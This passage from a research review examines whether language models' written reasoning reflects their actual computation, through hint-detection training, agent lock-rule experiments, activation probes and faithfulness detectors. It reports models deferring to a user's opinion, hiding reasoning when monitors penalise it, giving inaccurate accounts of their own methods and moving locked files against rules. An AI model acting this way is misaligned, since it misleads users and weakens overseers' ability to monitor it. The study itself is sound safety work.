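Hase and Potts score the results with the geometric mean of two rates: how often the simulator detects a real influence, and how often it correctly finds none. A model cannot do well by blaming every answer on a hint, since the second rate would then be zero. Training raised GPT-OSS-120B's score by 31 to 48 points on four sets of questions. On the set that asks whether one sentence follows from another, the share of influences detected rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%.

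The improvement carried over to hints that the model had not seen in training. On these hints, the score of the largest Qwen3 model tested rose from 35% to 70%. Training also beat the best prompt by 25 points, although that prompt described the test to the model. Training usually lowered accuracy on the tasks by only one or two points.

In one example, a woman asks whether it was wrong to eat the doughnut her husband was saving, and adds that she thinks the answer is no. Before training, GPT-OSS-120B mentioned her opinion in its chain of thought, briefly weighed the question and answered no. Hase and Potts incorrectly say that this chain does not mention her opinion, but it does give no sign that the opinion affected the answer. After training, the model wrote that such behaviour is usually considered unacceptable, and then wrote, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective".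 It still answered no, so the training made its deference visible but did not remove it.

The method improved the simulator by only about two points when the altered prompts were ordinary related questions, such as the same question about a different substance. On two of the four question sets, that gain came from more predictable answers rather than better reasoning text. Training on hints did not help with these related questions, or vice versa.

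Training also helped little with hints against an answer, such as a comment in the prompt that marked an option as incorrect. The score on these hints rose only from 53% to 57%, while the score on hints in favour of an answer rose from 34% to 72%. So the model had not learned a general ability to report what influenced it.

Reinforcement learning for correct answers does not reliably make written reasoning faithful. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* found that it can make reasoning easier to monitor early in training, but that this effect depends strongly on the training data, including their diversity. Basu and Chakraborty cite a study by Han and colleagues (2026) in which such training lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points while accuracy held steady. That result is hard to reconcile with their own claim that reinforcement learning is what makes reasoning genuine.

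A more general approach is to reward reasoning that carries information about the output. For a given prompt, the mutual information between the chain $Z$ and the output $Y$ is

$$I(Z; Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid Z),$$

where $H$ measures uncertainty in bits. If a model answers yes half the time and its chain always reveals which answer is coming, the mutual information is one bit. If its chains for yes and for no look the same, it is zero. This reward needs no labels for good or bad behaviour. In several test environments, it kept models from hiding their reasoning even when training also penalised them for what a monitor caught. A second method does use labels, and rewards chains that help a monitor reach the right verdict.

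*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* proves that nonzero mutual information between the chain of thought and the output is necessary for a monitor to work, but not sufficient, because the monitor may be unable to extract the information or may judge it badly. A simpler problem is that a chain ending with "so the answer is C" reveals the output completely, even if it never mentions the hint that suggested C.

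## Experiments on agents that reason before they act

In the tests so far, a model received a question, wrote some reasoning and gave one answer. An agent's prompt grows with every command and observation, and some of what the agent read earlier stops being true when the agent or an outside event changes the environment. Agents therefore have more ways to go wrong, but experiments on them are easier to score. The program that simulates the environment tracks facts such as whether a file was locked, so nobody has to judge the reasoning text to find out whether an action broke a rule.

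Long interactions make results noisier. In *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) ran five models ten times each on BFCL, a benchmark in which models call software functions to carry out requests. Scores on single requests barely changed between runs, but scores on longer conversations varied by up to about 3%, because a small early difference can lead to different calls later. Packing the same history into one long message, instead of using the model's usual format, lowered scores by 6 to 8%. A gap of a few points between two agents may therefore come from variation between runs or from how the history is formatted.

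### ReAct and its examples

ALFWorld, the household game in which ReAct's authors tested their agent, has six types of task, such as putting an object somewhere or heating it first. Yao and colleagues gave the agent two worked examples with written thoughts, both from the same type of task that it then had to solve. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, changed these examples and measured how many tasks four models completed:

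| Worked examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ReAct | 27.6% | 44.7% | 23.3% | 56.6% |
| All thoughts moved to the start | 46.6% | 61.9% | 43.3% | 50% |
| A stock phrase in place of each thought | 30% | 41% | 36.6% | 30% |
| One example from another type of task | 28.3% | 17.9% | 16.6% | 60% |
| Both examples from another type of task | 1.6% | 5.2% | 0% | 6.6% |

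Verma and colleagues concluded that neither the placement nor the content of the thoughts explains ReAct's performance, and that the models mostly imitated similar examples. The claim about placement is well supported, since three of the four models did better with all the thoughts at the start. But the claim about content does not fit Claude 3 Opus, the strongest model tested, whose successes fell by almost half when a stock phrase replaced the thoughts.

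All four models did far worse when neither example matched the type of task. A missing command could explain some of these failures, because an example about moving an object never shows how to heat one. But GPT-3.5 Instruct also fell from 52% to 9% when the examples showed how to put one object somewhere and the task was to put two there, which requires no new command. Zhao and colleagues' small models failed similarly on an unfamiliar number of steps.

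These results are from April and May 2024. In the newer experiments below, the prompt describes the task and the available actions instead of showing solved examples, so the agent has no similar solution to copy.

### A lock rule with and without reasoning

Mouseli and Moayedi turned the story about toggled locks into a small file system with three log files and a report. In eight turns, the agent must archive every unlocked log file, never touch a locked file, and leave the report locked. The first message lists whether each file is locked. After the second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job toggles a random lock and reports which file it changed, but not the new state. The agent can check whether a file is locked, but this uses a turn.

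The prompt always contains all earlier observations and commands, so the agent has everything it needs to work out the current state. Both main models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, can run with or without reasoning on the same weights, which rules out differences between models as an explanation. The researchers measured

$$V = \frac{\text{attempts to move or delete a locked file}}{\text{all attempts to move or delete a file still waiting to be archived}}.$$

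They also varied how much of each earlier turn stayed in the prompt. In the table, "reply" means the short text, often including a brief explanation, that the model wrote after its reasoning.

| Agent | Qwen3-8B: $V$ | Qwen3-8B: tasks completed | Qwen3.5-9B: $V$ | Qwen3.5-9B: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts directly | 22.8% | 44% | 15.2% | 35% |
| Reasons; only commands stay in the prompt | 1.9% | 76% | 4.8% | 53% |
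| Reasons; replies stay too | 2.3% | 74% | 3.7% | 53% |
| Reasons; replies and reasoning stay | 1.4% | 76% | 3.4% | 65% |

The agents that reasoned archived more files than the direct agents, so they did not avoid violations by doing less. With Qwen3-8B, the direct agents checked a lock about three times per episode, compared with about one and a half times for the agents that reasoned. A failure to check therefore does not explain the direct agents' violations. Reasoning also lowered the violation rate at every size of Qwen3 tested, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

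Serial depth explains little of the difference, so this is weak evidence that written steps help the model track toggles. Of the direct Qwen3-8B agent's violations, 112 involved log files, and in 106 of these the last explicit information about the file was that it was locked, with no toggle since. The agent only had to find that information and obey the rule. No agent broke the rule before the first toggle, so the toggle announcements may have disrupted the agent's use of facts that they did not change, though Mouseli and Moayedi did not test this.

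### Reasoning now or keeping earlier reasoning

Reasoning could help an agent in two ways. Writing it gives the model extra computation for the present decision, and keeping it in the prompt gives later decisions something to consult. If $V$ depends on whether the agent reasons and on what stays in the prompt, the two effects are

$$\Delta_{\text{gen}} = V(\text{direct, commands}) - V(\text{reasons, commands}),$$

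$$\Delta_{\text{ret}} = V(\text{reasons, commands}) - V(\text{reasons, everything}).$$

For Qwen3-8B, writing reasoning lowered violations by 20.9 percentage points, while keeping it lowered them by only 0.5 points, a drop that could be due to chance. Writing reasoning also had the larger effect on violations for Qwen3.5-9B, but keeping the reasoning clearly helped that model complete tasks, mostly because it locked the report at the end more often.

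Keeping earlier text mattered more when the agent did not reason at the current turn. On 400 saved decisions, keeping the text cut the direct agent's violations from 5.25 to 1.25 per 100 decisions with Qwen3-8B, and from 9.75 to 1.25 with Qwen3.5-9B. Part of this drop came from the agent acting less. The direct Qwen3.5-9B agent with full notes safely moved log files 24 times, while the agent that reasoned afresh without notes did so 67 times.

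Notes also go out of date. The researchers took cases where an earlier reply had correctly said that a file was unlocked, and then announced a toggle that locked it. When Qwen3-8B acted without reasoning first, it moved the newly locked file in 31 of 75 cases if it could see its old replies and in 10 if it could not. The researchers also scored responses to toggles in either direction from 0 to 1, where 0 means the announcement made no net difference to whether the agent moved the file and 1 means the action always changed to match. With old replies in the prompt, fresh reasoning raised this score from 0.07 to 0.33 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.11 to 0.31 for Qwen3.5-9B.

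Even the agents that reasoned missed many changes. In all of Qwen3-8B's remaining errors in the test with the newly locked file, the history contained an earlier toggle of the same file. Numbering the announcements, so that the model could tell new ones from old ones, halved these unsafe moves from 26 to 13 of 75, but had no clear effect when the model acted without reasoning first.

In other experiments, too, the value of keeping earlier reasoning depended on the task. In sixteen-turn episodes of the lock task, keeping it lowered Qwen3-8B's violation rate from 4.6% to 1.7%, even though the agent also reasoned at each turn. Liu, Qian and colleagues found that keeping it improved the multi-turn BFCL scores of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B by roughly 2 to 5%. *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026) reports that in conversations, keeping Qwen3.8-Flash's earlier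 reasoning lowered average results on three tasks and raised them on a fourth.

Earlier reasoning can also act as an example of how to reply. When Mouseli and Moayedi presented the task to Qwen3-8B as plain text, part of the benefit of keeping old reasoning was that the model went on reasoning. When they kept only old commands, it wrote fewer than 20 characters of reasoning on 87% of turns. With the old reasoning in view, this happened on only 13% of turns, and violations fell from 17.7% to 7.6%.

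### Filler, borrowed reasoning and a correct table

Extra text might help regardless of its content, as dots did for Pfau and colleagues. To test this, the researchers took 400 saved prompts per model and put different text before the next command. One version used a dot for each token in the model's own reasoning. Another used the model's reasoning from a different episode. A third replaced the reasoning with an accurate table of every file's lock and location.

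| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B: violations / attempts | Rate | Qwen3.5-9B: violations / attempts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 / 43 | 49% | 21 / 52 | 40% |
| Dots | 27 / 58 | 47% | 21 / 53 | 40% |
| Reasoning from another episode | 23 / 28 | 82% | 10 / 25 | 40% |
| Accurate table | 32 / 101 | 32% | 20 / 128 | 16% |
| The model's own reasoning | 3 / 52 | 6% | 2 / 46 | 4% |

The rates are higher than in full episodes because every prompt comes from the third turn or later, after the first toggle, and because the model always chose its most probable next token. Comparing the rows still shows that neither extra length nor fluent text about the task produced the benefit.

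More surprisingly, the models still tried to move many locked files when a table directly before the command correctly listed them as locked. With the table, Qwen3-8B checked locks 18 times instead of 155 and issued 148 move commands instead of 79. Its violation rate per attempt fell, but its total number of violations rose. The model could read the table almost perfectly when asked about a lock, so it failed to apply that information when deciding whether to move a file.

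Nadgir and colleagues found that models solving equations did well when their text stated the current equation. An agent seems to need more than the current state, because several commands may be possible and a rule determines which are allowed. With written reasoning, the model can work through that choice before it acts, whereas with a table it has to choose during the forward pass that produces the command.

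### Swapping one fact in the history

Mouseli and Moayedi also made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file started locked. Each model reasoned about both versions, and the researchers then swapped the reasoning between them to see whether the model's action would follow the reasoning or the history. Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file after the reasoning it wrote for that version, but it did so in 43 of 114 pairs after the reasoning it wrote for the unlocked version. For Qwen3.5-9B, the count rose from zero to 41 of 104. When the researchers kept the reasoning fixed and changed the history instead, the decision to move the file changed in at most two pairs.

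These pairs had no toggles. In a harder version, a toggle reversed the file's starting state, so the model had to update that state. The table shows in how many pairs the agent moved the file, out of 122 for Qwen3-8B and 303 for Qwen3.5-9B.

| Reasoning supplied | Qwen3-8B: file now locked | File now unlocked | Qwen3.5-9B: file now locked | File now unlocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 4 | 98 | 13 |
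| Written for this history | 4 | 37 | 7 | 12 |
| Written for the other history | 39 | 4 | 12 | 7 |

Without reasoning, both models tended to act on the outdated value. Qwen3-8B tended to do the opposite when it used its own reasoning, but returned to the outdated value when that reasoning was swapped. For Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning greatly reduced unsafe moves but did not increase correct ones, and swapping the reasoning made little difference.

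The researchers also asked the models about the lock and scored their answers by the chance that a locked file received a higher "locked" score than an unlocked one, so 0.5 means guessing. When toggles had reversed the last stated value, Qwen3-8B scored 0.28 without reasoning and 0.77 with it. Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.56 with or without reasoning. Its reasoning seems to have made it avoid risky moves without reliably working out the new state, which a count of violations alone would not show.

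A smaller edit changed only the words that said whether the file was locked. Across both models, this altered whether the agent moved the file in just one pair. One edited text read "unlocked (don't touch)", and the agent still left the file alone. The actions therefore appear to follow the plan in the text more than its statements about individual locks.

These swaps are strong evidence that the written reasoning affects the action, but weaker evidence that it fully explains the action. By the end of the reasoning, the model may have little left to do except carry out its plan, and the swaps do not show why it wrote that plan.

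### Measuring the gap between belief and action

An agent can represent the situation correctly and still choose badly. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) call this the knowing-doing gap in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*. They narrowed it in simple gambling problems and tic-tac-toe by using reinforcement learning to train models on their own written reasoning.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured a similar gap in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*. Their agent, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal on a 9×9 grid. At each step it saw the whole grid and whether it held the key, but not its earlier moves, and then chose left, right, up or down.

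The researchers trained probes, small classifiers that read information from a model's activations, to estimate where the agent was, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. Combining these estimates gives a probability distribution $q$ over possible states, which they treat as the agent's belief. They also inferred a value $g(s)$ for each state $s$ from the agent's own choices, using inverse reinforcement learning, a method that looks for the values that best explain observed behaviour. If $T(s,a)$ is the state that follows action $a$, the belief-action gap for the chosen action $a_t$ is

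$$R = \max_a E_{s\sim q}[g(T(s,a))] - E_{s\sim q}[g(T(s,a_t))].$$

The gap measures how much value the agent gives up compared with the best action under its estimated belief. Suppose the probes give an 80% chance that the agent is in a cell where going right has a value of 2, and a 20% chance that it is in one where going right has a value of 0. Going up has a value of 1 in both cells. The expected values are 1.6 for right and 1 for up, so an agent that goes up has a gap of 0.6.

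Over 3,194 decisions, Okcu and colleagues found an average gap of 0.467 when they forced the agent to act before any reasoning, and 0.268 after it reasoned. But the estimated beliefs became less precise. On states not seen in training, the probes identified the exact location 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after it. The researchers conclude that reasoning can make actions more consistent with beliefs without making the estimate of the state more precise.

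But the gap can also shrink just because the belief becomes vaguer. In the example above, a belief split evenly between the two cells makes right and up equally good on average, so the gap for going up drops from 0.6 to zero even though the agent makes the same move. A broader measure, which also counts what the agent loses by not knowing the state, fell only from 0.681 to 0.582. For states the probes had not been trained on, it fell from 0.700 to 0.670.

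The values are also uncertain. The researchers fitted one set to actions before reasoning and another to actions after it. The first set predicted only 29.2% of new actions, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves, and the second predicted 45.2%. The gap may therefore have shrunk partly because the second set described the agent's actions better. The drop is suggestive, but the separate experiments on the reasoning text provide better evidence of how the agent chose its moves.

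### When the choice of action settles

Okcu and colleagues tracked how a decision formed by interrupting the agent's reasoning at up to 80 points and forcing it to choose a move. The move the agent finally made had an average probability of 0.35 over the first tenth of the reasoning and 0.92 over the last quarter. The most probable move changed six times on average and typically settled 49% of the way through, so about half of the reasoning came after the last change.

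This resembles post-hoc rationalisation only in the second half. Even there, an observer could not have known at the time that the choice was final, because when the eventual action already had a probability above 0.9, the preferred action still changed later in 8.9% of cases. Settling on an action also did not usually follow the correction of a factual mistake. Only 14 of the 682 changes in the preferred action came with a change in whether the model answered questions about the current state correctly.

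The reasoning could still redirect the agent. The researchers gave it the prompt from one decision and part of the reasoning from another decision that had ended in a different move. The move from the second decision had an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, compared with 0.13 to 0.17 for the move from the first. This held even when they used only the first tenth of the reasoning. In ordinary decisions, the eventual move had a much lower probability at that point, so the selected texts may not have been typical.

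Adding a single sentence that said the second most likely move was correct also often changed the agent's preferred move. It did so in every case where the agent's eventual action had a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases where that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in 9.6% of cases. An agent that follows one unsupported sentence does depend on its text, but not in the way careful reasoning requires.

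The halfway point does not hold for every task. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) followed a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model through 250 repeated prisoner's dilemma games, in which each player can cooperate or defect and the best choice depends on how the opponent will respond. The model's belief about an opponent that always defects settled 29% of the way through the text, its belief about one that copied the model's last move settled at 88%, and its action settled only at 98%. The two studies define settling differently, but the order fits a task in which the model has to identify its opponent before deciding how to play.

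Written reasoning did not always improve the model's belief about which opponent it faced, because more text gave it more chances to abandon the right answer. In 94.6% of the rounds against the copying opponent that ended with the wrong identification, the model had identified the opponent correctly at some earlier point.

For simpler decisions, a probe can often predict the action before the reasoning starts. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) used probes to predict whether two reasoning models would call a software tool. The probes separated the two outcomes with scores above 0.9, where 0.5 means guessing. Adding an activation pattern associated with calling a tool made the models call one when they otherwise would not have. When asked to play a song with only a volume control available, one model normally refused. With the added pattern, it reasoned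 its way to setting the volume to 100.

It is unsurprising that the choice can be predicted early here, because the prompt often makes it obvious whether any available tool fits. The intervention also continued while the model wrote its reasoning and its action, so it does not prove that the initial activations alone determined the choice. But the invented justification shows that plausible reasoning can accompany an action caused largely by something other than that reasoning.

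### Training improves direct actions too

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do CoT Training Gains Land in LLM based Agents?*, found that training agents to reason did not widen the gap between reasoned and direct actions. The gap should widen if written reasoning is what makes agents better. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, and a Llama model, on ALFWorld, on elementary science experiments in the text game ScienceWorld, and on BFCL. The training examples contained reasoning followed by an action. At several checkpoints, the researchers had the model either reason as usual or start its reply with the action.

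Direct and reasoned actions improved in parallel and increasingly agreed. On tasks that the models had not trained on, reasoned actions stayed better by about the same margin. When GPT-5.4 compared the two actions in the same situation, it also preferred the reasoned one at a roughly constant rate. Reasoning was therefore still useful, but the models could use much of what they had learned without it.

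Liu and colleagues then replaced a model's reasoning with a random text that supported a different action. Later checkpoints more often kept the action they would have chosen directly. The researchers take this as a sign of growing reliance on the prompt. It could also be an improvement, since a random text describes another situation and a good agent should ignore it. Swapping a single lock value is a cleaner test of reliance, because the substituted reasoning otherwise fits the history.

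They propose a cause in the way attention passes information to the action. At action position $t$, one attention unit adds up information $v_i$ from earlier tokens, each with a weight $\alpha_{t,i}$:

$$o_t = \sum_i \alpha_{t,i} v_i.$$

If $L_t$ is the training loss on that action token, then

$$\frac{\partial L_t}{\partial v_i} = \alpha_{t,i}\,\frac{\partial L_t}{\partial o_t}.$$

Tokens that receive more attention also receive more of the training signal that passes through attention. An agent's prompt contains instructions, observations and past actions, and is usually much longer than its reasoning. When the models produced an action, prompt tokens received nearly 80% of the attention and, when gradients were measured directly, 73 to 85% of the total gradient. Training on the action may therefore strengthen a shortcut from the prompt to the action.

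The calculation is correct, but attention is a poor measure of influence. A few reasoning tokens, such as "move the tomato to the microwave", could determine the action even if hundreds of prompt tokens receive most of the attention. The reasoning tokens may also contain information that the model has already taken from the prompt. As further support, Liu and colleagues found that direct and reasoned answers did not agree more as training progressed on mathematics, medical and science questions with short prompts, but those tasks differ from household games in many ways besides prompt length.

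### Training less on the action

If the shortcut comes from training on actions, training on them less should weaken it. Liu and colleagues randomly chose 30% of the training examples and ignored the loss on their action tokens. With $M(t)=1$ for reasoning tokens and 0 for all others, the loss on such an example is

$$L_{\text{reasoning}} = -\sum_t M(t)\log p(y_t \mid \text{prompt}, y_{<t}).$$

The model still learned to write the reasoning in these examples, and it learned to choose actions from the other 70%. The same masking can be used with reinforcement learning. The following scores are for unfamiliar tasks after that kind of training:

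| Model and training | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | BFCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3-4B, masked actions | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-8B, masked actions | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.69 |

Masking helped in every case here and did not lower scores on familiar tasks. After masked training, the models also no longer became more resistant to conflicting reasoning. The advantage of reasoning before acting over acting directly generally grew in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, but results in BFCL were mixed.

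The results at different masking rates cast some doubt on the explanation. With supervised fine-tuning on ALFWorld, Qwen3-8B scored 0.55 without masking, 0.61 with 10% of actions masked, 0.63 with 30% and 0.60 with 70%. If pressure from the action tokens were the main problem, masking only 10% of them should not bring most of the benefit. Masking may work partly by preventing the model from fitting its training actions too closely, however it predicts them.

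The ALFWorld scores also show how much has changed since 2024. Even with ordinary reinforcement learning, Qwen3-8B completed 86% of tasks from two unfamiliar types. One type was putting two objects in a place, similar to the task GPT-3.5 Instruct failed after seeing examples with one object. Qwen3-8B had trained extensively in the game and its prompt listed the permitted actions, so the result doesn't test learning from two examples. But its skill did carry over to new types of task.

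### Why the experiments disagree

Borrowed reasoning often redirected the agent in the lock and grid experiments, but this effect weakened in the training experiment. The choice of model cannot fully explain this difference, because Qwen3-8B appears on both sides of it. However, Qwen3.5-9B's response to a toggled lock shows that even models from the same developer can differ.

Training is a more promising explanation. Mouseli and Moayedi, like Okcu and colleagues, tested models without further training on their tasks, whereas Liu and colleagues followed models as they practised one environment for several epochs. A model that has seen many similar situations can learn which action usually comes next, and then needs the written reasoning less. This could be pattern matching or a real procedure that now fits into one pass. The lead of reasoned actions stayed flat on unfamiliar tasks, but this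 doesn't show which of the two is correct.

The task probably determines how far such practice can go. In one ALFWorld example, the agent had to put a cool tomato in the microwave, and the history already showed it taking the tomato. Its reasoning suggested examining the tomato again to check its temperature, which added little because the prompt had already narrowed down the next action. The lock task requires the agent to combine scattered facts with a rule, and a long prompt alone did not remove the need for reasoning. In the sixteen-turn episodes, the agent broke the rule in 28.5% of attempts when it acted directly, but in only 4.6% when it reasoned first, even without any old notes.

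The studies also report different quantities. A model can increasingly ignore conflicting text and still follow its text most of the time, and a random text is easier to resist than one that is wrong about a single lock. Training Qwen3-8B on the lock task and repeating the one-fact swap at each checkpoint would show whether training or the task is responsible for the difference. If training is responsible, direct violations should fall and the swap should lose its effect. If the task is responsible, the agent should keep following the borrowed reasoning even after it becomes good at the task.

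## Computation that models do not write down

A language model does all its computing in its activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. The text records only the token that each pass produces. Most of the experiments so far changed the text and observed the effect on the answer or action. Other researchers work directly with the activations, reading information from them or changing them.

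### Reading and editing activations

At every layer, and for every position in the text, a model holds a list of several thousand numbers. Call this list $h$. A probe of the kind Okcu and colleagues trained reads one fact from it, for example whether the file in the lock story is unlocked:

$$P(\text{unlocked} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b).$$

Here $w$ gives each number a weight, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ turns the total into a probability between 0 and 1. To train the probe, researchers run the model on thousands of stories about locks, save $h$ at a chosen point in each, and adjust $w$ and $b$ until the output matches the true state. If the probe also works on new stories, the activations contain information about the lock.

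But the model may not use that information. Suppose one number in $h$, $c$, is 1 if the file is unlocked now and 0 if it is locked, and another, $s$, records the starting state the same way. If later layers use only $s$, a probe can read the current state perfectly from $c$, but the model will answer wrongly whenever the lock has been toggled an odd number of times. Mouseli and Moayedi's agents behaved a little like this when they tried to move locked files even though they could read a table of locks.

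A probe can also compute something that the model never computes. If $h$ contains the starting state and, separately, whether the number of toggles is odd, a flexible probe can combine the two into the current state. A probe that only takes a weighted sum cannot do this, which is one reason to prefer simple probes.

Researchers edit the activations to find out what the model uses. They add a pattern to $h$, or replace part of $h$ with the same part from a different run, and then let the model continue. In the example, changing $s$ reverses the answer, but changing $c$ has no effect on it.

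Edits can also mislead by switching on a mechanism that is normally idle. Suppose a later layer contains a unit that computes $\max(0, c - 3)$ and pushes the answer towards "unlocked". Since $c$ never exceeds 1 in normal runs, the unit outputs zero in them. An experimenter who adds 5 to $c$ activates the unit, sees the answer change, and may wrongly conclude that the model normally relies on $c$. Copying values from real runs makes this less likely, but a value that is ordinary in one run can still be inconsistent with the other activations in another.

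### Two ways to add 36 and 59

In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 when it answers directly. They found two parallel routes. One estimated the size of the sum, and the other used the 6 and the 9 to determine that the last digit was 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method children learn at school, in which they add 6 and 9, carry the 1, and then add the tens.

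The model's explanation described the school method, which is a correct way to add but not the one the model used. The model had probably learned to explain addition from human explanations, and had learned to do addition separately. The explanation came after the answer, so it could not have affected the answer. If the model had first written that 6 + 9 = 15, later passes could have used that line.

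The example also shows that unwritten computation isn't necessarily pattern matching in the sense used so far. Changing 59 to 58 changes the second route's output, so the answer depends on the right features of the problem, even if part of the method works like a memorised table of digit pairs.

### Answers that appear before the text ends

In longer problems, researchers can check when the answer first appears in the activations. The position paper *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (Wang, 2026) describes experiments in which researchers could tell from reasoning models' activations whether an answer would be correct before the text had fully stated it. Stopping the models at that point reduced accuracy little or not at all.

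When a probe finds the final answer partway through the written reasoning, the model may still have needed the steps before that point. Suppose a model writes down the arrangement of five cups after each of ten shuffles, then spends ten more lines checking its work. A probe halfway through would find the final answer, and stopping there would do no harm, but the model needed the first ten lines to produce that answer. To test whether a model needed any written steps, researchers have to probe for the answer before it writes the first line.

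A probe's accuracy needs to be compared with a baseline. If a model answers yes to 80% of the questions, a probe that always predicts yes will be right 80% of the time without using any information from the model's activations.

Some tasks seem to pass this stricter test. Before a model wrote any reasoning, Esakkiraja and colleagues could often predict from its activations whether it would call a tool. In Lanham and colleagues' experiments, the chain of thought rarely changed the answers to easy science questions but changed most of the answers to algebra problems. The model had probably not formed its final answers to the algebra problems before it began to write. How early an answer forms therefore depends heavily on how much work the question requires.

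### Comparing the text with the activations

A probe for the answer does not show whether the written steps match the model's computation. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes VERITAS, a method meant to detect a mismatch. It translates activations at many points in the network into words, then looks for patterns that distinguish faithful chains of thought from unfaithful ones.

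The translation uses a tool called the Jacobian lens. If $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and $L$ is the last layer, the lens for layer $\ell$ is the matrix

$$J_\ell = E_t\left[\sum_{t' \ge t} \frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

Each derivative measures how much a small change at layer $\ell$ changes the last layer, at the same position or a later one. Researchers average these derivatives over a large collection of ordinary text. Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ then estimates its effect on the last layer, and the model's usual output step converts that estimate into probabilities for words. For example, an activation in the middle of the network might make words about checking more likely, even if the model has not written any such words.

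The researchers found the relevant words by comparing pairs of chains for the same question, one labelled faithful and one unfaithful. They divided each chain into phases and averaged the activations at the ends of sentences and clauses. At each layer and phase, they subtracted the unfaithful average from the faithful one and kept the words whose lens directions best matched the difference. Pairing chains by question removes most of the effect of the question's topic.

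For a new chain, VERITAS measures how strongly these words are present at each layer and phase. It summarises where they appear, which ones appear and how they change. A linear classifier then predicts whether the chain is faithful.

The following results are for a Qwen3 model. Balanced accuracy is the average of accuracy on faithful chains and accuracy on unfaithful chains, so guessing scores 50%. This version of VERITAS leaves out the summary of which words appear.

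| Method | BonaFide | AQuA (algebra) | LogiQA (logic) | TruthfulQA | HLE-Bio (hard biology) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A language model reads the chain | 58.1% | 67.3% | 60.6% | 57.1% | 44.4% |
| Cut the chain off and ask for an answer | 53.7% | 57.8% | 69.5% | 72.2% | 50.5% |
| Probe in the middle of the chain | 75.8% | 62.3% | 46.1% | 72.6% | 54.5% |
| Probe at the end of the chain | 81.9% | 73.0% | 56.1% | 55.9% | 51.7% |
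| VERITAS, two summaries | 83.1% | 73.3% | 71.3% | 76.4% | 60.3% |

Language models that read only the chain did poorly, so the activations contained information that was hard to get from the text. On BonaFide and AQuA, a probe at one well-chosen point did almost as well as VERITAS. But the better probe was at the end of the chain for some datasets and in the middle for others, and the main advantage of VERITAS was that it did not require choosing a point. No method did well on the hard biology questions.

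The full version averaged about 74% across both models tested. Wang, He and colleagues report relative gains of 28.4% over a language model judge and 16.0% over ordinary probes, or about 16 and 10 percentage points.

The words also gave a rough picture of how faithful and unfaithful chains differed. In faithful chains, activations stayed close to words about the question's context, and words about checking became more common later in the chain and deeper in the network. In unfaithful chains, words about context faded early, and words about explaining and reporting replaced them. The researchers suggest that these explanations have become detached from the task.

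This evidence is correlational, since the classifier can use any difference between the two groups of chains. For example, if unfaithful chains more often end in wrong answers, the classifier may partly detect uncertainty. Pairing chains by question does not prevent this, because a model can answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. A stronger test of whether the activations that VERITAS identifies are part of the computation would be to edit them and check whether the answer changes.

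### The claim that reasoning is mainly latent

In the position paper, Wenshuo Wang argues that researchers should treat activations as the main object of study when they study reasoning, and written text as only a partial view of it. The paper compares this position with two others. Each makes different predictions:

| What mainly carries the reasoning | What experiments should find |
|---|---|
| The written text | Changing a relevant step changes the answer, and the same amount of other text does not help |
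| Extra computation of any kind | The same amount of computation gives a similar gain, whatever the text contains |
| Latent states, meaning activations that hold intermediate results | These results appear before the text or without it, and editing them changes the answer |

Wang accepts that there is evidence for all three. Written steps matter when a system's answer has to depend on them, for instance when a program calculates the result from them. Extra computation matters too, as with the dots in Pfau and colleagues' network. But extra computation does not explain why particular activations predict whether an answer will be correct, or why changing a few of them can improve reasoning.

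Some evidence for the latent view comes from probes that detected an accurate representation of a situation in a model's activations even when its output was biased. In other experiments, models retrieved a linking fact internally before they wrote it down. For example, to name the climate of France's capital, a model might retrieve Paris without writing it. Researchers have also improved accuracy without a chain-of-thought prompt by strengthening a few features inside a model. In larger models, the gain approached that from written reasoning.

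Researchers have trained models to pass activations forward in place of words, and these models can do better than models that reason in writing on problems that require exploring several options. Although this shows that a network can learn to reason without text, it doesn't establish that ordinary models trained to write their steps do most of their reasoning without text.

Comparing written text with activations is also conceptually difficult, because text affects a model only through activations. Each pass first turns the words into activations, so if a model writes "unlocked" and uses it in the next step, the reasoning passes through both. Wang addresses this by asking whether an experimenter can influence the answer more by changing the text or by changing the activations. But there is no common scale for comparing a change to one word with a change to a thousand numbers, so a larger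 effect may only reflect a larger edit.

Wang sets a high standard for the rival view that text carries the reasoning. When the meaning of a step changes but the amount of computation does not, the answer must change to match. Other text of the same length must not produce the same benefit, and the model's answer must not be determined before it writes the relevant steps. Wang says that most current research does not meet this standard.

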